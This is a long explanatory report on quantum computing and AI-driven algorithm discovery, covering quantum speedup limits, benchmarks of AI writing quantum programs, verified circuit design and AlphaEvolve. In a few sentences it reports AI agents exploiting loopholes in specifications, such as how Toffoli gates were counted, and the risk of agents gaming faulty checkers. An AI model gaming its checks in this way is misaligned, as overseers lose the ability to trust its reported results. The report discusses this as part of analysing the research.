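Most of a language model's computation is linear algebra, which quantum computers could speed up exponentially. The best-known quantum algorithm for this, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009, solves large systems of linear equations. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, enough to represent a billion unknowns. Under the right conditions, the number of steps grows with the number of qubits rather than the number of unknowns.

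The exponential speedup depends on three strict conditions. The computer must be able to calculate the entries of the matrix (the table of coefficients) from a compact rule, because loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes at least a billion operations. Small errors in the input must cause only small errors in the solution. The user must also want only a summary of the solution, such as an average, because each run yields at most thirty bits. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that the exponential speedup vanishes if the matrix comes from stored data or if the user needs the full solution.

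A trained language model is stored data of this type, with no known compact rule for its billions of parameters. Hoefler and colleagues expect their future quantum computer to read one gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of the ordinary chip's rate. At that rate, reading 100 gigabytes of parameters once would take about 13 minutes, and a language model uses its parameters for every token.

Spiropulu and Neven (2026) are far more optimistic in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* and describe a possible way round the problem. Neven co-authored a quantum algorithm for training certain neural networks. Ordinary training takes about t·n² steps for n examples and t passes through the data. The quantum version would take about n steps to load the data and then about log n steps for each pass. With a trillion examples, one pass would fall from 10^24 steps to about 10^12, nearly all of them for loading, and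 later passes would take very few steps.

The plan depends on quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold the data and let the algorithm query it in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a large, error-corrected QRAM at an acceptable cost. Holevo's limit would also apply again if someone wanted the finished parameters as ordinary numbers, to run the network on ordinary chips.

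Other methods avoid QRAM. Spiropulu and Neven point to "quantum oracle sketching", published in 2026 and co-written by Neven. It feeds a long stream of ordinary data through a small quantum state, and can then sort the data into classes with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer would need. This is a real theoretical advantage on classical data, but it reduces memory use without speeding up the computation.

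Exponential speedups on classical data can also disappear when someone finds a better ordinary algorithm. In 2018 Ewin Tang found one that removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum method for recommending products. Asked whether such theoretical advantages matter in practice, Spiropulu and Neven answer, "We don't know yet." Researchers mostly find out what works in machine learning by trying it, and today's quantum computers are too small to try quantum methods on data sets of practical size. Such a speedup may still prove possible, but there isn't enough evidence to assume it.

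### The argument from the limits of computation

Grabowska and Gunia's main argument against a quantum route to superintelligence, which has little to do with running times, begins with two limits on what computers can do. Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved, for example, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved, but the computing resources required grow explosively with the size of the problem. They think a technological singularity driven by quantum computers would have to overcome both limits.

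Quantum computers can't solve any problem that ordinary computers could never solve, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate any quantum computer. Most researchers believe that quantum computers also can't efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check once found. Grabowska and Gunia conclude that nothing suggests quantum computers would produce superintelligence by overcoming these limits.

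The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence requires either feat. People don't appear able to solve Turing's problem in general, and a machine could far surpass them without solving it. Computability is also separate from speed. A 1990 computer with enough storage could compute every token that a current language model writes, but too slowly for anyone to use the model. Bostrom's sped-up brain simulation also computes nothing that a slower one couldn't. Showing that quantum machines stay within Turing's limits therefore doesn't refute Premise 2.

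More relevantly, Grabowska and Gunia find no evidence that quantum computers would greatly speed up general reasoning, even if they greatly speed up some other calculations. They discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Several studies report quadratic speedups in how such a program chooses its actions, but a quantum processor doesn't shorten the wait for each action's result, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup here too. The argument shows only that evidence is missing, so a new algorithm could overturn it. Given the break-even times above, that algorithm would need much more than a quadratic speedup.

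### What a quantum computer could do for an AI

The best case for combining AI and quantum computing is that an AI could use a quantum computer as an instrument. Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-founded a quantum networking company, and Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so both stand to benefit if the field succeeds. But their case for quantum simulation rests on well-understood physics.

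AI models in chemistry learn from calculated examples of how atoms and electrons behave. When electrons strongly influence one another, ordinary computers can only approximate their behavior, and the errors carry over into the models. A large quantum computer could supply more accurate examples, and in some fields it might be almost the only source of them. To model the fuel in a fusion reactor, for example, researchers need to know how a fast particle slows down in extremely dense, hot matter. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of such data from experiments would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

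In one early experiment, Google's Willow processor calculated how information spreads through a complex quantum system, and Spiropulu and Neven say it did this better than classical supercomputers. In another, Google and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that related measurements of nuclear spins can reveal the shape of small organic molecules. The next goal is to do the same for proteins, which could add to the data AI uses to predict their structure.

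Quantum computers might also learn directly from quantum sensors. A 2022 experiment by Google and several universities showed that a quantum computer that processes quantum states directly can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than a classical method needs. The experiment worked on processors as noisy as today's, but practical use would require a way to move fragile quantum states from a sensor into the computer.

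All this could make AI much better at chemistry, materials science and physics. It offers little for software design, where the useful data are code, test results and users' reactions, none of which is quantum data. Quantum simulation might also help find materials for faster chips, though people would still have to build the factories. Spiropulu and Neven themselves expect AI and quantum computing to merge by the time AI is a hundred years old, in about 25 years.

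### The machines of 2026

Existing quantum computers are far too small for the calculations described above. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (July 2026) measures machines by how many operations they can complete in one computation. Recent demonstrations of quantum advantage used a few thousand operations to run random sequences of gates, a task chosen because it is hard for ordinary computers. At that size, nobody can fully verify the output. The plan estimates that early practical uses will need between a million and a billion operations, and that broad usefulness in chemistry, materials and optimisation will need between a billion and a trillion. For comparison, the 2.4-minute search that would match one ordinary core needs about five million gates.

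Larger machines would still be fast at only some tasks. McArdle and colleagues at Amazon's quantum computing centre collected estimates of running times on future error-corrected computers. Calculating the lowest energy of a molecule would take about 8 hours on 2.2 million physical qubits, and breaking a common type of encryption key would take 17 minutes on 1.9 million. Calculating the lowest energy of a solid material would take 14 years, and one method of choosing a financial portfolio would take 240 quadrillion years. The estimates rest on different assumptions, and newer techniques would greatly reduce the portfolio figure, but the range is wide enough to show that running time depends heavily on the problem.

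The number of qubits needed is falling quickly. Ostrovsky (2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*) reported in TIME magazine that two papers, from Google and the start-up Oratomic, suggest machines able to break internet encryption may arrive sooner than expected. Computers that use atoms as qubits have needed 100 to 1,000 atoms for each reliable qubit, but Oratomic's design needs about three. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a rival company, called many of the design's assumptions "untested". Google and the internet security company Cloudflare now aim to be ready for such machines by 2029.

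AI contributed to Oratomic's result, so it is already helping to design quantum computers, which is part of the loop that enthusiasts describe. But the AI ran on ordinary chips, and the researchers spent months checking the algorithm it produced.

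## Whether AI will write quantum programs for us

The second half of Premise 3 is that an AI able to program can also write quantum programs. Writing quantum programs can mean four jobs of very different difficulty: coding a known algorithm in a toolkit such as Qiskit, shrinking a circuit (the list of gates a program applies to its qubits), designing a new circuit for a given problem, and finding a new algorithm with a large, proven speedup. AI now codes short programs well, and in 2026 AI agents improved on published designs, both in shrinking circuits and in designing new ones. These results don't show that AI can find a new algorithm on the scale of Shor's.

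### Coding a known algorithm

This complete Qiskit program entangles two qubits:

```
from qiskit import QuantumCircuit
qc = QuantumCircuit(2, 2)
qc.h(0)
qc.cx(0, 1)
qc.measure([0, 1], [0, 1])
```

The `import` line loads Qiskit's circuit tools. `QuantumCircuit(2, 2)` creates two qubits, which both start at 0, and two ordinary bits to hold the results. `qc.h(0)` applies a Hadamard gate, which puts qubit 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1. `qc.cx(0, 1)` applies a controlled-NOT (CNOT) gate, which flips qubit 1 in the part of the combination where qubit 0 is 1. The pair is now in an equal combination of 00 and 11. The last line measures both qubits. On a machine without noise, about half of all runs give 00 and the rest give 11.

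Many tutorials contain this program, so even older language models could write it. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computers Aren’t Quite Ready For LLM Vibe Coders, Study Finds* describes a 2025 test in which GPT-4 wrote it correctly in all five attempts for IBM's simulator. Every version for IBM's real quantum computers failed because GPT-4 used outdated commands to connect to them. GPT-4 also did far worse with a less common toolkit from the company Xanadu.

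Current models are much better. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 530 quantum programming tasks at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. On the standard version of Qiskit HumanEval, a set of 151 short problems with automatic tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98.7% at the first attempt. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a freely downloadable general model, solved 95.1%, while the best of three models trained specially for Qiskit solved 67.2%.

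The hard version of the same benchmark requires several steps of circuit design, and Astra scored highest on it, with 63.8%. Its scores ranged from 85.7% on preparing and analysing quantum states to 20% on quantum information. On 31 of the 151 hard problems, every model failed all five attempts. Extra attempts helped the best models very little. On three of the four benchmarks with automatic tests, Astra solved no more problems with five attempts than with one, so a computer five times faster would not have helped it solve more of them.

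Feedback can help much more than repetition. In *QBugLM*, Pham, Nguyen and Usman (2026) inserted one bug at a time, such as a missing gate or a rotation in the wrong direction, into five standard five-qubit circuits. One AI agent located the bug and another repaired it. A simulator then compared the repaired circuit's results with the original's, and the agents saw the outcome before trying again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next, a single retry raised the success rate from below 25% to above 80%.

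Most of the detailed results come from a circuit that finds a hidden string of bits, the same type of task that Quantum Computing Report suggested giving to ChatGPT. After two retries, each model repaired between 80% and 100% of the bugs in every category. But the feedback depended on a correct copy of the program, which someone writing a new program wouldn't have.

Published scores can also be much too low or too high because of flaws in the tests. Seefried and colleagues built a benchmark of longer scientific tasks and found that one group of its tests required exact figures that the instructions did not call for. Removing those requirements raised Astra's score on that group from 0% to 94.1%, with the same answers. In an older benchmark, QuanBench-117, they found that the current grading program never ran the tests, so a wrong program could pass. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was recorded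 as passing with a circuit that should have been equivalent to a CNOT gate but wasn't.

Companies that sell quantum coding tools claim more than these studies support. Ur Rehman's *Classiq Introduces AI Agent for Quantum Software Development* reprints an April 2026 press release in which the software company Classiq calls its agent "expert-level" and says it can develop applications that are ready to run on real hardware. The release contains no test results. Such an agent can plausibly turn a plain description into a short working program, since general models already can, but that is far from expert work.

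### Why a wrong program can look right

Suppose a programmer adds the line `qc.z(0)` to the program above, just before the measurement. This gate reverses the sign of the 11 part of the combination. The program still runs without an error message and still gives 00 half the time and 11 the other half. But if the pair were part of a larger program, the reversed sign could make the right answer cancel out instead of the wrong ones.

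With two qubits, a simulator can list all four amplitudes and show the mistake. At 16 bytes per amplitude, simulating thirty qubits takes about 17 gigabytes of memory, and simulating forty takes about 17,600. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for checking a general circuit on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits. Many useful programs will need hundreds or thousands of error-corrected qubits, and no existing quantum computer is large enough to test them.

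Some answers are easy to check, no matter how the program found them. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, or an encryption key by trying it. The calculated energy of a complicated molecule has no such test, so a wrong number can look as reasonable as the right one.

Even a right answer doesn't prove that the quantum part of a program worked. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, describes on his blog a contest to break an encryption key with a quantum computer. After the organisers chose a winner, another programmer replaced the winning program's quantum calls with random numbers and got results that looked the same. Ordinary code can find a short key by checking random guesses.

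Programmers can avoid the simulation limit for some circuits. The most resource-intensive parts of a quantum program often do ordinary arithmetic on a combination of many numbers at once. Khattar and colleagues at Google call these "kickmix" circuits. If a kickmix circuit starts with one definite number, it never creates a combination, so a simulator needs to track only one bit per qubit and an overall phase (the generalised form of a plus or minus sign). Such a simulator can check circuits of more than 100 million gates on a single processor core.

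Testing every possible number would still take too long, so the checker picks test numbers at random. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 10,240 random tests would be less than one in 2^128. The checker derives the test numbers from the circuit file, so changing the circuit changes the tests and nobody can prepare for them. A failure rate below 1% may be good enough for code-breaking, where the user can recognise a wrong key and run the program again.

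### Shrinking circuits

Before a quantum computer can run a program, a compiler has to translate it into gates the machine supports. On many machines a gate can act only on neighbouring qubits, so the compiler adds SWAP gates to bring distant qubits together. Every extra gate takes time and can introduce an error.

In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to work on three compiling problems. On a grid of 64 qubits, the agents needed 73% fewer SWAP gates than a standard method. For eight-qubit circuits, they cut CNOT gates by up to 66%. They also found a way to represent electrons on a 225-site lattice that made the quantity being minimized 37% lower than with the usual representation and 23% lower than with a leading specialist program.

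All three cases could be checked exactly without simulating a quantum state. For the SWAP problem, a program replays the moves on a map of the grid and confirms that the right qubits meet. The 73% figure is weaker evidence than the comparison with the specialist program, because a simple rule had already beaten the standard method on every case before the agents started.

Crichigno and Flammia also had an agent write the checking programs, which they tested on deliberately wrong circuits before the search began. One draft would have accepted circuits that left out a necessary clean-up step and so used half the resources of a correct circuit. An agent searching for the circuit that used the fewest resources could easily have found that gap and returned a useless circuit.

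Shrinking circuits also lowers the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption. In March 2026, Google published a new estimate for breaking the encryption that protects Bitcoin, but it withheld the circuits for security reasons and released only its test program. The organisers of a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, then used that program to judge circuits for point addition, which makes up most of the computation when Shor's algorithm attacks this type of encryption. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing. With the help of AI coding agents, they cut the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half.

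The leading circuit needs 1,227 qubits and an average of 722,917 Toffoli gates, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), which uses it as the core of a larger design. But the contest used a simplified form of the operation, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) calculates that adapting a contest circuit to the full algorithm adds 11 qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates per addition.

The contest worked because its checker gave an answer within seconds. A faster ordinary computer would have let the agents try more circuits, as Premise 1 suggests, but also exploit a faulty checker sooner. Crichigno and Flammia note that some circuits in the contest were only approximately right and suited to the inputs used to test them. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits attacked Google's original test program by looking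 for an input that would make it misreport the resources a circuit uses.

### Designing new circuits

Circuit design has a fixed goal but many possible methods. *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (Finger, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by the quantum computing company Quantinuum and the AI company Hiverge to design circuits for three small molecules: lithium hydride, water and fluorine. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that builds a circuit gate by gate, while a simulator measured how close each circuit came to the molecule's lowest energy. The system kept the best programs and returned them to the model to improve.

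The resulting programs reached the accuracy chemists need, including at distances between atoms that the search had not used. They also needed fewer two-qubit gates and fewer circuit runs than two established methods. But ordinary computers can already calculate these energies exactly, which is how the team measured the errors. Finger and colleagues don't expect this family of methods to work for large molecules, so the project is evidence that AI can improve a quantum method, but much weaker evidence that the improved method will be useful.

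The start-up Oratomic used a similar search to design a code-breaking machine. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 26,000 physical qubits could break a common elliptic-curve key in a few days. Earlier estimates for such attacks were typically in the millions of qubits. Robert Huang, one of the paper's authors, told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse". He then tried OpenEvolve, a free tool that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. It went through thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in what Huang called a novel way. He said that without it, the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up.

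John Preskill, a pioneer of the field and another author, said people still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI. The draft paper didn't mention AI, though the team said it would publish a separate account. Huang's testimony is good evidence that AI mattered, but interviews can't show how much of the saving came from AI and how much from better error-correcting codes.

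The most detailed evidence comes from Google's *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of Gemini 4 agents designed circuits too large to simulate and had to supply a mathematical proof for each one. A researcher first writes a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The specification states what the circuit must do and leaves blanks for the circuit, the resources it needs and the proofs. The agents fill in the blanks, and a separate program checks that the proofs hold and that nobody has changed the specification. A valid proof covers every input the specification allows, so nobody has to run the circuit.

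The table gives the results for four of the five problems. Cost here means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which take especially large resources to run on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | Cost of the AI design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | over 108 million | 370,000 | over 290 times |
| Slowing of a fast particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
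| Light-driven chemistry in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

The agents made most of their improvement to the arcsine circuit before they needed proofs. Using only kickmix circuits, which they could test in seconds, they cut the resources required by a factor of about 260. Allowing other gates and proving the result saved a further 11%. The fusion circuit is too general to test this way, so it needed a proof.

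The fusion design also contains a real idea. The earlier circuit described electrons by their momentum throughout. The agents' circuit switches to a grid of positions to calculate the forces between particles, where it can use the physical law that at most two electrons can occupy any point. This cut the number of repeated steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step requires 1.42 times as much computation.

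Google is reporting on its own model, but it has published the specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check them. Shirobokov and colleagues also updated several earlier designs with later improvements before comparing them, which makes the reductions more credible. Even so, the three simulations are still far too large for the first error-corrected machines.

People still had to choose the problems and write the specifications, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In some cases the agents found loopholes, such as a way to exploit how the specification counted Toffoli gates without improving the circuit, and had to try again with a corrected specification. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean-QuantumAlg* that machine-checked proofs in general can't guarantee that a program solves the problem its user had in mind. Their system separates the statements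 people must review from the proofs a computer can check. Once people had checked the shared framework, they had to review less than 1% of the imported code for nine known algorithms that AI had translated into Lean.

### Finding a new quantum algorithm

A circuit that needs one-twelfth of the resources is valuable, but Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speedup. No work published up to mid-November 2026 appears to credit an AI with a quantum algorithm that has a large, proven speedup of that kind.

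A claim of quantum speedup needs a lot of support. *QuantumMind* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes possible speedups and rejects incomplete ones. A proposal must identify the structure in the problem that the algorithm would use, how the computer gets its data, what it returns and why the number of steps is small. It must also account for known limits and earlier work. The system beat seven alternatives on 582 tasks, but the scores measured how well it analysed possible speedups, so a high score doesn't establish that a new algorithm exists.

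*From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case so far. A researcher at Tsinghua University had a hunch that a method that works well for approximating functions with a sudden jump might lead to new quantum algorithms. In conversation with the researcher, AI turned the hunch into a list of possible directions. The researcher chose a direction that used a known mathematical identity, and an AI system called AIM helped extend it to other matrix problems and drafted theorems and proofs.

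The outcome was an 84-page paper with a new family of quantum algorithms for matrix equations. People corrected the AI-assisted work at important points. They rejected one approximation that was valid only under a hidden condition and replaced a first estimate of the number of steps that was too loose. AI clearly helped to find the algorithms, but people supplied the starting idea and decided which results were true and worth keeping. The work also extends a branch of quantum computing that began with the 2009 algorithm for linear equations.

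Google's agents also came close on the fifth of their problems, where they found a new version of Grover's search for a computer that can check several candidates at once. When the task is to find all the right answers, this version needs up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than the best published methods. For a computer that checks one candidate at a time and needs just one right answer, the agents only matched the known method, which the proof from the 1990s shows can't be beaten.

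Agents might find this job harder than shrinking circuits because half an idea for an exponential speedup usually earns no score. A circuit with 5% fewer gates scores slightly better, so an agent can improve it step by step, and a faster computer lets it take more steps. But proof checking now lets an AI test an idea without a quantum computer, and the latest claims about ordinary algorithms are much bolder. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two AI-generated manuscripts from October 2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which claim that ordinary computers can solve 3-SAT, a famous hard logic problem, in far fewer steps than most researchers thought possible. Neither has passed peer review, though Anthropic's comes with a version in Lean.

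## How AI systems find new algorithms

AI systems have achieved more with ordinary algorithms than with quantum ones. Since 2025 they have found several algorithms that beat the best published versions, and Google uses some of them daily in its data centres. This supports the other half of Premise 3, that an AI able to program can invent algorithms as well as code them. But most gains so far are modest improvements to known methods, and the best-documented searches worked only because a program could score every attempt.

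### What counts as new

Researchers use "new algorithm" for results of very different value. Some are tuned implementations, which perform the same calculation as before but arrange it to suit a particular chip. Others are better heuristics, which are improved rules of thumb, such as packing the largest suitcases first, that usually work well but come with no guarantee.

Other results reduce the number of steps a method needs. If a method takes 7n^2.8 steps on an input of size n, lowering the constant from 7 to 6 saves 14% of the steps at every size, while lowering the exponent from 2.8 to 2.7 saves a larger share as n grows.

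A new method solves the problem using a different idea. One such idea produced the 25,000-fold saving in sorting a million names. People who expect AI-designed algorithms to transform computing are mostly thinking of gains this large.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It can rewrite hundreds of lines of code in any programming language. One well-known predecessor, FunSearch (2023), used a language model to rewrite a single function of up to 20 lines. Another, AlphaTensor (2022), could only find ways of multiplying matrices, which it learned to do by trial and error.

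Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person writes an evaluator and a seed program. The seed has to run, but it can be crude. Markers in its code show which parts the system may change.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and builds a prompt around it. The prompt also contains other past attempts with their scores, instructions and sometimes background such as research papers.
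3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives a piece of the old code and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. It starts with easy tests, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. Selection favours high scores but keeps some variety, so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.
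6. The loop returns to step 2, typically thousands of times.

The original version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of the ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Neither had to be right often, because the evaluator discarded bad edits.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) takes up most of the computing in a language model. The school method for two 2×2 matrices, A and B, needs eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

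p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The sum of p₁ and p₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the result. The standard method also uses two products for this entry, but p₁ and p₂ also help to produce other entries, so five more products are enough for the remaining three.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but it needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This saves work when the entries are large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 blocks by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes only a million additions. The algorithm therefore cuts each large matrix into four blocks, forms seven block products, and computes each product the same way. For two 4×4 matrices, this means two rounds and 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

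AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Such a scheme has 48 coefficients for each multiplication, or 2,304 in total. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1,099 combinations, so no computer could try them all. Checking a single candidate is easy, because its coefficients only have to satisfy 4,096 equations. AlphaEvolve began with a standard numerical search program, which starts from random coefficients and adjusts them to reduce the error. It improved this program through 15 successive changes, which included adding random noise and a penalty for coefficients far from a whole or half number. The improved program then found the 48-multiplication scheme.

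The saving grows when the scheme is applied recursively. Multiplying two n×n matrices, where n = 4^k, then takes 48^k multiplications instead of 49^k, so the exponent of n falls from log₄49 ≈ 2.807 to log₄48 ≈ 2.792. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, k is 6 and (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88, so the new scheme uses about 12% fewer multiplications.

Additions cancel this gain if the splitting continues down to single numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives operation counts that imply 230 additions and scalings for one use of an efficient version of the scheme. Two rounds of Strassen need 198. The new scheme saves one multiplication but adds 32 simpler operations. The table compares the total operations for multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices.

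| Method | Multiplications | All arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 68.7 billion | 137.4 billion |
| Strassen | 13.8 billion | 96.8 billion |
| 48-multiplication scheme | 12.2 billion | 100.0 billion |

In practice, programmers would stop splitting much earlier, because chips multiply blocks of a few hundred rows very efficiently by the school method. With blocks of 256 rows, the new scheme has only two rounds and needs 2,304 block products instead of 2,401, a saving of 4%. Moving the blocks in and out of memory can easily cancel this saving. Rounding errors also build up faster than in the school method. The 2026 version by Dumas and colleagues reduces these errors, but it needs 284 additions and scalings instead of 230.

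### Whether it broke a 56-year record

In 2024, Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* reported a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, found with numerical methods and no language model. Novikov and colleagues later presented AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices. Kaporin's paper also includes a scheme with 32 multiplications for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, which is among the 14 records that Novikov's team claimed. AlphaEvolve still deserves credit for an exact 4×4 scheme, which its evaluator produced by rounding the coefficients. The check that Kaporin cited for his 4×4 scheme was exact only to within rounding error.

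The record was also narrower than it sounds. AlphaTensor found a scheme in 2022 that needs 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. Some older schemes also use fewer than 49, but they rely on a × b being equal to b × a. That isn't generally true when a and b are blocks of a matrix, so nobody can nest these schemes to multiply larger matrices.

Exponents lower than 2.792 are known. In 2013, A. V. Smirnov published a scheme for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.774. Theorists have brought the exponent down to about 2.37, but with constants so large that nobody uses their methods.

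AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices used complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme was of little use for the real numbers in an AI model. A month after the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to turn it into a scheme with ordinary fractions, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Their work also independently checks that the original scheme is correct.

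### What Google saved

AlphaEvolve's most useful results may be the less glamorous ones inside Google. Only Google can measure these savings, although it also relies on them.

One is a rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should run a new job. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor time can't accept more work, so its memory goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score:

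score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine on which the job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory scores −3. One on which it would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, so the first machine gets the job. The formula's last two terms penalise any imbalance between these two shares, which keeps both resources usable. This one-line heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and Google had used it for over a year before announcing AlphaEvolve.

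AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve. This made the multiplication routine 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. The overall gain was small because, by Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time.

AI shortened the search for this improvement to days, though not to hours. Novikov and colleagues compare that with several months of engineering work, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares it with weeks.

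In a third project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The benefit was smaller than the announcement might suggest, because the ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

The AlphaEvolve team tested the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

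The scheduling rule is a better heuristic, the training improvement is a tuned implementation, and the matrix scheme lowers an exponent for one family of algorithms. None of them changes how people solve the problem in the way that Strassen's idea did. They are still valuable, because 0.7% of Google's computing is a lot, but they don't suggest that the system could produce a new foundation for computing.

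### Why the search needs an evaluator

AlphaEvolve needs a person who knows how to measure success. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, tell customers to supply a description of the problem, a working seed program and the code that scores each attempt. Novikov and colleagues place problems that require experiments by hand outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A second language model can score qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that automatic tests remove.

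Google's engineers also arranged some problems so that AlphaEvolve couldn't produce a wrong answer. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that other software has already determined can run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but wouldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. In the training routine, AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the calculation itself.

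AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, and made it 32% faster. Its evaluator compared the new code with the old on random inputs, a test that could have missed a rare error. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Inventing an algorithm also involves choosing what to measure. The scheduler's evaluator simulated Google's data centres using records of past jobs, and the team tested the winning rule on recent jobs that the search had not seen. A simulation that left out memory would have given a useless rule a high score. An AI could write such a simulation, but somebody would still have to confirm that it matched the real data centres.

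### Whether speed is what limits the search

Testing candidate programs can take far more computing than writing them. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each new program, because it needs only thousands of attempts. At that rate, testing 2,000 programs would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years on one machine. Google shortens this by running the tests on many machines at once.

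Some of the waiting remains because each improvement builds on earlier ones. Suppose each of the 15 changes to the matrix search had needed a 100-hour test that couldn't be split between machines. Running those tests one after another would have taken 62 days, or an hour and a half on a machine 1,000 times faster. For problems of this type, Premise 1 is largely right, and results in hours are plausible.

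But a faster computer doesn't shorten every test. When AlphaEvolve worked on the training routine, it timed each version on the AI chips that would run it. Writing the code on a faster computer wouldn't shorten those measurements, because they depend on the speed of the chips.

Published experiments also show that speed isn't the only limit. Novikov's team switched off parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and gave each version the same computing budget. On the matrix problem, one version always started from the seed program instead of building on its best attempts, another had no background information in its prompts, and a third used only one small language model. All three did clearly worse than the full system. The evidence is limited because the system's own developers ran the tests, and they tried only two problems with three runs of each. Still, it suggests that a faster computer running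 a weaker model or a cruder search would lose part of its advantage.

FunSearch needed millions of attempts from small language models, and larger models didn't help it. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. Better models and a better search thus reduced the number of attempts about a thousandfold, which matches the speedup from the imagined computer. The comparison is rough because the two systems worked on different problems and AlphaEvolve uses much more computing on each test.

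Human ideas can help as well. For some matrix sizes, the team got better results by putting its own suggestions into the seed program.

### The systems of 2026

AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product and is used far outside computer science. Hong's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* reports work on power grids, disaster forecasting and logistics, and a 30% cut in errors made by software that detects DNA variants. These are all still problems where someone can calculate a score.

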